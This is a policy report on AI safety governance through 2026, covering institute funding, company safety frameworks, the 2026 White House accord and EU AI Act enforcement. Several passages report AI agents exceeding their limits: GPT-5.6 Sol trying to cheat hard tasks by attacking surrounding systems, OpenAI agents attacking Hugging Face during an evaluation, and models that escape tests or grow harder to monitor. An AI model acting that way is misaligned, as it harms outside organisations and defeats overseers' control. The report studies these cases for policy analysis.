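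Private investment affects the institutes through pay. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the government struggled to recruit people for testing because they could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. He wanted enough money to bring in talented people for "tours of duty". If an employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million spent entirely on staff pays for 40 people, but only 20 if the cost rises to $500,000. An institute with a flat budget can lose capacity when companies bid up salaries.

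Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* offers some evidence that the difference between the British and American budgets affects the two institutes' work. In July 2026 it put the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's, though the DSIT and FedScoop figures suggest a wider funding gap. In their published documentation for GPT-5.6 and for the Mythos and Fable models, OpenAI and Anthropic respectively credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Money is probably not the only reason, because the British institute started earlier and the companies' documents may not cover everything CAISI found, particularly in classified work.

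More money alone would not have made officials heed CAISI's evaluations. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's models days before the administration restricted their export, but Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the decision. Transformer argued that the centre lacked authority and influence as well as funds.

An institute also needs things other than money, such as access to AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic promised Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the £100 million of public money for the lab. The credits will presumably cost the companies less than their face value. They also make a public safety body more dependent on the companies whose products it may have to worry about.

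### Comparison with a regulator of chip exports

Nuclear and aviation regulators inspect plants and certify aircraft, and the AI institutes have no comparable duties. The Bureau of Industry and Security is a closer comparison, since it belongs to the same US department as CAISI and enforces export controls, including those on advanced AI chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation put the bureau's fiscal 2026 budget at $235 million, after a 25 per cent increase. That was more than 23 times CAISI's $10 million.

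The bureau controls exports of many other goods, so it needs a larger staff. But its budget may have been too small to police even the chip trade. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbied for the increase, pointed to reports that underfunding had contributed to widespread smuggling of chips to China. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would give the bureau $414.2 million, about 76 per cent more.

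If CAISI had received as much as the bureau did in 2026, $235 million, private investment in the 2025 calculation would still have been almost 1,100 times public safety money. A ratio in the thousands therefore does not show on its own that a government is neglecting an industry. The comparison with the bureau is more informative because it shows what Congress will fund when an agency has a law to enforce. CAISI has no such law, and a budget of that size would be hard to justify for a body that companies can ignore.

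### Growth since 2023

Until the autumn of 2026, public money for AI safety grew more slowly than private investment in AI. Growth measured from early 2023 would look very high because public funding was then almost zero, so the institutes' first regular budgets are a fairer starting point. The American institute's appropriation did not change for three years, and the British institute's planned budget fell by 9 per cent between 2025/26 and 2026/27. Meanwhile, the four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77 per cent in one year.

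Healey's extra £120 million changes the British trend. If the institute spreads it over three years, its annual budget will rise by two-thirds, from £60 million to £100 million. That is a large increase for a public body, but smaller than the increase the companies planned for 2026 alone.

The increase could be much larger in the United States, but in late November it was still a proposal. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill to give CAISI a basis in law and $20 million a year. He told Kratsios at the July hearing that the centre would eventually need about $100 million. He had already offered and withdrawn an amendment for that amount, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have supported the amendment. By November the proposal was for $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's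 *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), and Republicans hoped to pass it before the new Congress met on 3 January.

Such a bill would permit the spending, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September none of the AI bills that had cleared the House Science Committee had reached the House floor. *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027* (Neenan, 2026) noted that government funding would run out on 11 December and that Congress might pass a stopgap. A stopgap usually continues the previous year's spending, which would leave the centre with about $10 million for the time being.

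The demand for more money also had a more recent cause than the warnings of 2023. When Obernolte argued for it in July 2026, he cited OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The centre he wanted to expand had come out of the 2023 surge, but in the three years since, Congress had not agreed to pay for a bigger one.

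## Company commitments and safety policies

Promises from AI companies cost taxpayers almost nothing, and governments obtained the first ones before any AI safety institute existed to check them. Some were lists of commitments that companies signed at a government's request. Others were frontier safety policies, in which a company publishes rules for which safeguards it must have if its models have dangerous capabilities. No company had such a policy before September 2023. By March 2026 twelve did, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

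### From the White House to Seoul

The seven companies that went to the White House in July 2023 made eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They would test major new models for, among other things, help with biological weapons, help with cyber-attacks and an ability to copy themselves. They would also protect unreleased weights from theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on each significant new model. The testing and reporting applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company could bring out a new model as capable as GPT-4 without owing the public a report. Eight more companies signed in September. By then the White House had changed the comparison to the signing company's own best model, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do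 AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It set out a series of AI Safety Levels, and a model that reached a certain capability would need the next level's safeguards. The most demanding consequence, quoted in PC Gamer, is that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

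The British government then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit and listed nine practices for them to cover. Several companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published answers in the last week of October. Many answers described what the company already did, and few set a threshold at which the company would change what it did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which did set thresholds, followed in December (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

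Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at the Seoul summit, sixteen companies, including xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Williams and Freund counted twelve policies, which means at least four of the sixteen companies still had no comparable policy a year after the deadline.

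### From threshold to safeguard

A frontier safety policy identifies a harm and a capability that would make it much more likely. The company tests its models for that capability. If a model has it, or might have it, the company must put certain safeguards in place before going further. For example, OpenAI publicly applied its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

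OpenAI's framework addresses severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

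OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. During this test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tried it on a hardened browser and operating system, where it produced an attack that escaped the browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, where it had placed no earlier model.

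OpenAI then needed safeguards against two dangers: people misusing Astra, and Astra taking harmful actions nobody had asked for. In tests where people tried to talk the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra still complied with about one request in twelve, so OpenAI added automatic filters and gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. To test for the second danger, OpenAI set very hard tasks and left an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring that stops suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the monitoring could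 interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

Outside testers took part, but OpenAI made the decisions. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. This leaves room to dispute whether OpenAI kept its own rule. In early August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, four days before announcing that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI says that new safety requirements were in place by then. That may well satisfy the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges when it has done so.

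### What the surge caused

The White House commitments would probably not have existed without the surge. Fortune (2023) reported them amid public fascination and concern about the new AI tools, and the administration had called in the heads of several AI companies that May. But not all of the content came from the surge. EPIC, a privacy group, points out in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that NIST had released its own voluntary AI risk management framework six months earlier. OpenAI had also had outside experts test GPT-4 before its release in March. The surge therefore produced a signed document, but the leading companies had already begun some of the practices in it.

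Anthropic's policy was probably the least influenced by the surge. Former OpenAI employees had founded the company in 2021, largely out of concern about safety. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, had tested early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources. Its evaluation team then helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy. Anthropic also had a commercial motive, since a reputation for caution helps it recruit researchers and sell to businesses that are nervous about AI. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped the policy would push its staff to build safeguards faster, lead competitors to adopt similar policies and perhaps inform laws. The last two hopes were more realistic in a year when governments were asking companies for such documents. The surge may have brought the policy forward by some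 months, but something like it would probably have appeared anyway.

The UK government asked companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and they did. Without that request, Amazon and Meta probably would not have published such documents that autumn.

It is harder to tell what led to OpenAI's framework. In the week before the Bletchley summit, the company announced a team to work on it, which suggests the summit played a part. But OpenAI published the framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic claims some of the credit. Williams and Freund agree that many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's. OpenAI had also talked about the dangers of very capable AI since its founding in 2015. The summit probably affected the framework's timing and Anthropic's example probably affected its form, but an outsider cannot separate the two influences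 with much confidence.

In May 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published a paper on testing models for extreme risks, with co-authors from several other organisations, including the Alignment Research Center. Much of that work must have preceded the surge. DeepMind released its framework four days before the Seoul commitments, which suggests that the summit determined the timing, but the company was already working toward such a policy.

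The Seoul commitments came out of the series of summits that began at Bletchley, so they were almost entirely a result of the surge. They had a visible effect in February 2025, the month of the deadline, when Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frontier safety policies. The surge seems to have made the most difference at companies that had paid relatively little attention to catastrophic risk. Their models were mostly less capable than those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which limits how much the deadline improved safety.

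### Whether companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough study of the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. Two team members separately looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed in 363 of 480 cases, about three-quarters. The team blames much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

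The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 25 out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 24, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, got 4. Companies did particularly badly on protecting model weights. The abstract gives an average of 17 per cent for this commitment and the results section gives 22.9 per cent, but the lower figure fits the individual scores. Eleven companies got nothing, three got two points out of three, and the other two must have got one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the American institute.

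These scores measure what companies disclosed, and could understate or overstate how well they kept their commitments. A company may protect its model weights well but prefer not to explain how. The commitments required public reports on models, but did not require companies to publish proof that they had kept most of the other promises. Some scores may be too high, because companies that made no audio or images got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images. Companies also got credit for any constructive step, even where their other behaviour contradicted it.

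The study cannot show that the pledges changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023. Its searches also covered company actions from the start of that year, so a practice that began six months before the pledge could still earn a point. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight about 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, the gap in scores mostly reflects differences between the companies that existed before the pledges.

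There is less independent evidence about compliance with frontier safety policies. Anthropic (2026) admitted to several lapses in an October 2024 entry in its log of changes to its policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The lapses look minor, but a company is under little outside pressure if it finds its own breaches, decides how serious they are and then loosens the rule.

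The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades developers on their policies and conduct. In the December 2025 edition, the highest overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control AI systems much more capable than people. Unlike Wang's count of promises kept, these grades depend on what the panel thinks a responsible company would do, and the institute has campaigned for stricter rules.

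### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that pledge when it took effect on 24 February. It divides safeguards into those that Anthropic will adopt whatever its competitors do and those that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic had previously promised to protect the weights of more capable models against theft by hostile states, but it now lists that protection among the recommendations.

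Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it concedes that this largely did not happen.

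Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments by making the change, and that some now saw such commitments from any AI company as worthless. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They note that, from version 2 onwards, a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also think the old rule gave the company a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, because it would then have to pause.

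Williams and Freund's argument about Anthropic's likely conduct is persuasive, but the pledge had value even if the company might have escaped from it. Breaking a public promise to pause would have been embarrassing, and keeping it would have signaled to governments that the danger was serious. A report in which the company calls the risk too high but explains why it went ahead anyway is a much weaker signal. Williams and Freund make this point themselves, and add that Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation if it believes its own account of the problem. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, so neither company's policy now guarantees that it would stop if its competitors did not.

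Version 3.0 added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. Outsiders will review these reports only in certain circumstances. Anthropic must also publish safety goals and grade itself against them. It promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as any company is.

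Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It had first activated its third level of protection in May 2025, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and version 3.0 commits it to maintain these safeguards. But in the month it activated them, Anthropic also changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective on 8 July, was the fifth version in less than five months. Between February and July, Anthropic also changed the threshold for help with new biological or chemical weapons. In February it applied to a model that could "significantly help" a capable team make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. By July the model had to be able to replace scarce world-class experts, but the weapon had to be only about as destructive as COVID-19. Anthropic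 said the revision was meant to track the real danger more closely.

Frontier safety policies still affected how companies released models in 2026, as the treatment of Astra shows. OpenAI had taken similar steps in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology. In these cases the policies led to more testing, stronger safeguards and some delay. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nonetheless describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

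### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to stress that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Five of the six signatories, all but xAI, had also signed the Biden administration's commitments in 2023, with Nvidia in the second group of companies to sign. The comparison below uses the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

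| | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Form | Three pages, eight commitments | One page, four "layers of controls and audits" |
| Testing | Internal and external testing for major releases | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Outside check | Experts try to find dangerous behaviour in the model | Auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls work |
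| Responsibility inside the company | Trust and safety teams | A team that checks the controls, and an independent board committee |
| Public reports | On each significant new model | None in the four layers |
| Future law | "Only a first step" towards binding rules | "May make sense to codify these steps" |

The accord is stronger on how companies run themselves. The testing promised in 2023 centred on releases, whereas the accord also covers training, and companies must make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. That clause presumably reflects the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. A board committee gives senior people a reason to read the auditor's findings. But a company can choose its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single method of testing. Fortune reported a similar gap in the 2023 commitments, which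 did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that sign them, and publicly verifiable. The accord suits its signatories reasonably well, since it is about companies that train and deploy frontier models. It does poorly on precision and public verification, and its publication commitments are weaker than those the companies made in 2023. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts the accord's reliance on "self-policing" with mounting calls for regulation. Those calls followed a summer of security incidents, and the incidents explain the accord better than the 2023 surge does, although the earlier commitments offered a precedent.

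The companies that made commitments in 2023 said they intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Congress has passed no such law, so by their own terms most of the commitments should still apply. Legislators elsewhere have made parts of them compulsory. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, through its code of practice, require large developers to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, or will once they take full effect. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic's risk reports also resemble those now expected of developers under California law and the European code. Companies still have considerable freedom over what their frameworks contain. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for its legal duties, and can keep rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy as it sees fit.

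## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act makes several of the companies' promises compulsory. To offer one of the most capable general-purpose models in Europe, a developer must test it, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that do not comply. The Commission's original proposal for the law contained none of these duties.

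### How the Act acquired a chapter on general-purpose models

The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. The proposal would have regulated AI by use. A few uses, such as social scoring by governments, would be illegal. "High-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets credit, would have to meet standards for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A model with no particular use did not fit this scheme, and its developer could argue that responsibility lay with whoever turned it into a recruitment tool.

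National governments noticed the gap before the surge. The Council of the EU, which represents them, agreed its version of the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT and too soon for ChatGPT to have influenced it much. The Council wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, and left the Commission to settle the details later. Its text set no special duties for the most capable models.

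The European Parliament adopted its version on 14 June 2023, in the middle of the surge. That text proposed separate duties for what Parliament called foundation models. Developers would have to assess and reduce foreseeable risks before release and register their models in an EU database. Makers of chatbots and image generators would also have to summarise the copyrighted material used in training.

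Negotiators then moved towards a two-tier scheme in which only the most capable models would carry the heavier duties. France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. They wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models, and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany hoped that their young developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, would compete with the American companies. According to *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024), safety advocates had mainly wanted rules for general-purpose models, but ended up defending the whole bill alongside a broad coalition of civil society groups because it seemed likely to fail.

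The institutions reached a deal on 8 December 2023. It kept fairly light binding duties for all general-purpose models and set more demanding ones for models with "systemic risk". It also let developers use a code of practice to show compliance, which gave the three governments a little of what they had asked for. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Some regulation of general-purpose AI was already on its way before the surge, but the separate tier for the most capable models was developed during it.

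### The duties and the threshold

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | Exempt, on conditions | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | Exempt, on conditions | Yes |
| Copyright policy and summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour | No | No | Yes |
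| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Security for the model and its hardware | No | No | Yes |

The last four duties bear on catastrophic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers they address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber-attacks, and loss of control over AI. It also lists threats to fundamental rights, so systemic risk covers more than mass death. The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, as an October 2026 report by the news site Arab48 explains. A developer therefore cannot avoid the heavier duties by letting everyone download its model.

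Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes such capabilities above the 10^25-operation threshold. At the rated speed of an Nvidia A100, that much training would take:

10^25 ÷ (1.9 × 10^20 per week) ≈ 53,000 chip-weeks

or about 1,000 chips running for a year. Chips in real use fall well short of their rated speed, so a developer would need more of them.

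A company contesting the presumption has to produce evidence about what its model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This requirement and the Commission's power to move smaller models into the upper tier make up for much of the crudeness of a compute threshold, but the regulator has to be able to judge the evidence.

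The Commission explained its choice of threshold in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), saying that the upper tier was for the most advanced models of the day and that only a handful of companies made them. As training runs grow, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can do so without a new law. If it raised the threshold to 10^26, the largest Llama 3 model would leave the upper tier unless the Commission designated it separately.

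### The code of practice

The Act's duties are brief and general, leaving open questions such as how much testing is enough. Independent experts drafted a code of practice to answer them, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, and calls for the kind of safety framework that several of them had already published voluntarily.

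OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused that July, saying it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers catastrophic risk, and criticised the rest, including the copyright rules on training data.

A company that does not sign the code still has to obey the law. Mätzler, who represents model developers before the Commission's AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers can either sign the code or meet the substance of its three chapters in some other way. He found the office very cooperative during the first year. It had little alternative, because the duties applied from August 2025 but the Commission's full powers did not begin until a year later. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on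 scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely in the meantime on alerts from a panel of scientists.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which would hurt it but would probably not determine whether it released a model.

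The power to keep a model off the market may matter more. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how this works. In an urgent case with a risk of serious harm, the Commission can block a model on the basis of a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings. It can also demand access to evaluate a model, including to the weights, the source code and the computers on which the model runs, and can make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing. No company has to give the British or American institute comparable access. Until August, the EU also depended on companies to offer it. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* mentions Anthropic's offer to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access to the Mythos model.

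So far the Commission has only requested information from companies. The AI Office sent the first formal requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler or the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks. Mondaq describes such requests as a preliminary step. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can carry out its own evaluation.

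OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both had already supplied documents voluntarily but that the AI Office considered these insufficient. On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its 60-member scientific panel, which includes Bengio, to discuss loss of control. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, that day's agenda also included concerns about whether people can still monitor what models do and about AI systems that improve themselves.

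Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. It exempts models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules would apply once a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market, though not to testing as such. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. That may support the Commission's reading because the agents attacked a working company, although OpenAI had not meant to conduct a real-world test.

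The attack took place in July, when the duties were already in force but the Commission could not yet impose fines, and this timing could give OpenAI's lawyers another argument. If the courts side with the companies, the Act would leave a large gap, because a very capable model can do harm before anyone offers it for sale. The official's reading narrows the gap, but it lets the Commission act only after an escape.

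The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, what had happened in Europe and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires but that the Commission still lacked the full picture. She adds in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. These gaps are a serious problem for a rule based on self-reporting. Virkkunen said an investigation was a possible next step. The Commission also asked about reports that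 new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

The AI Office may be too small for the work ahead. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, Agence Europe reports, far fewer than at the British institute, which has no law to enforce. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three European organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about their compute and test results. The request is sensible because the strictest duties currently depend on what companies say about themselves. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and a political ally of the Commission's president, has also said that enforcement falls short of what he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

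### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws, and the part on AI became law on 27 July 2026. Jackson Lewis' *Five Steps For Amended EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes the delay to the high-risk rules as the main change. The rules for uses such as recruitment were due to apply in August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

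The amendments did not postpone enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models. They also kept the bans on manipulative and other especially harmful systems, and the rule that chatbots must identify themselves as machines. The EU therefore delayed the core of the original 2021 proposal, which dealt with older worries about discrimination and jobs, but kept to its timetable for the chapter on general-purpose models, which it had added later. This gives some support to the view that talk of catastrophe drew attention away from everyday harms, although worry about European competitiveness explains the delay more directly.

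The package also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying *Politico*, reports that nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible that day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the national regulators that the Act requires. Those vacancies show that a European law can be in force and still be far from working, though they do not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which the AI Office enforces centrally.

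### Durability and its price

Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Virkkunen called the Act a "durable framework" when enforcement began. The EU's procedures partly support that description. To repeal the Act, the Commission would have to propose a new law, which would need the approval of a majority of the Parliament and at least 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the population. Trump, by contrast, could end Biden's executive order with one signature. For anyone who wants rules that survive a change of government, the difficulty of repeal is the best argument for having put them in the Act.

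The Act's chapter on general-purpose models is well protected against abolition, but opponents can weaken it without repealing the Act. The 2026 amendments went from proposal to law in about eight months. The Commission could also take many models out of the upper tier by raising the compute threshold, or make very little use of its powers.

Leicht argued in December 2024 that the Act had done too much political damage. In his view it had used up a lot of goodwill, was very unpopular in the member states that matter most for AI, and had left behind a French government bent on obstructing safety efforts. He also doubted that its rules would reach far as Europe's role in AI declined. The delay to the high-risk rules supports part of this. So does a *New York Times* account, cited in Uuk's October newsletter, that a law once admired as a blueprint has become a "cautionary tale" because of fears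 about competitiveness and shortages of staff and money. But the chapter that safety advocates cared about most survived the amendments, and the leading American companies have signed its code and answered the Commission's questions. Leicht's criticism of the Act's political effects therefore holds up better than his doubts about its reach do for this chapter.

Most of the developers with the heaviest duties are foreign, which has probably helped the chapter survive, because few European employers have to pay for it. The Commission must therefore enforce the rules against companies whose government opposes foreign regulation of AI. A developer that finds the duties too burdensome can keep a model out of Europe. Europeans could not then use the model, but attackers elsewhere could still use it against them.

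## State laws in the United States

Several of the companies with the heaviest duties under the AI Act are based in California, where legislators introduced a bill to regulate them, SB 1047, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which made California the first state with a law on the safety of frontier models. New York and Illinois followed. Congress has passed no such law, and since December 2025 the Trump administration has been trying to stop states from making their own.

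### SB 1047 and its opponents

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would also have applied if someone spent $10 million or more modifying such a model, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* (2024). The bill is linked fairly directly to the 2023 surge, since one of its main backers was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an affiliate of the non-profit that had published the statement on extinction.

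Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against intruders and a way to shut the whole model down, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harms", such as cyberattacks or the creation of weapons of mass destruction. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, but the developer would have judged the risk itself and would not have needed the state's permission. An independent auditor would have checked compliance. Operators of computing clusters would have had to find out whether their customers meant to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have updated the bill's scope and set audit standards.

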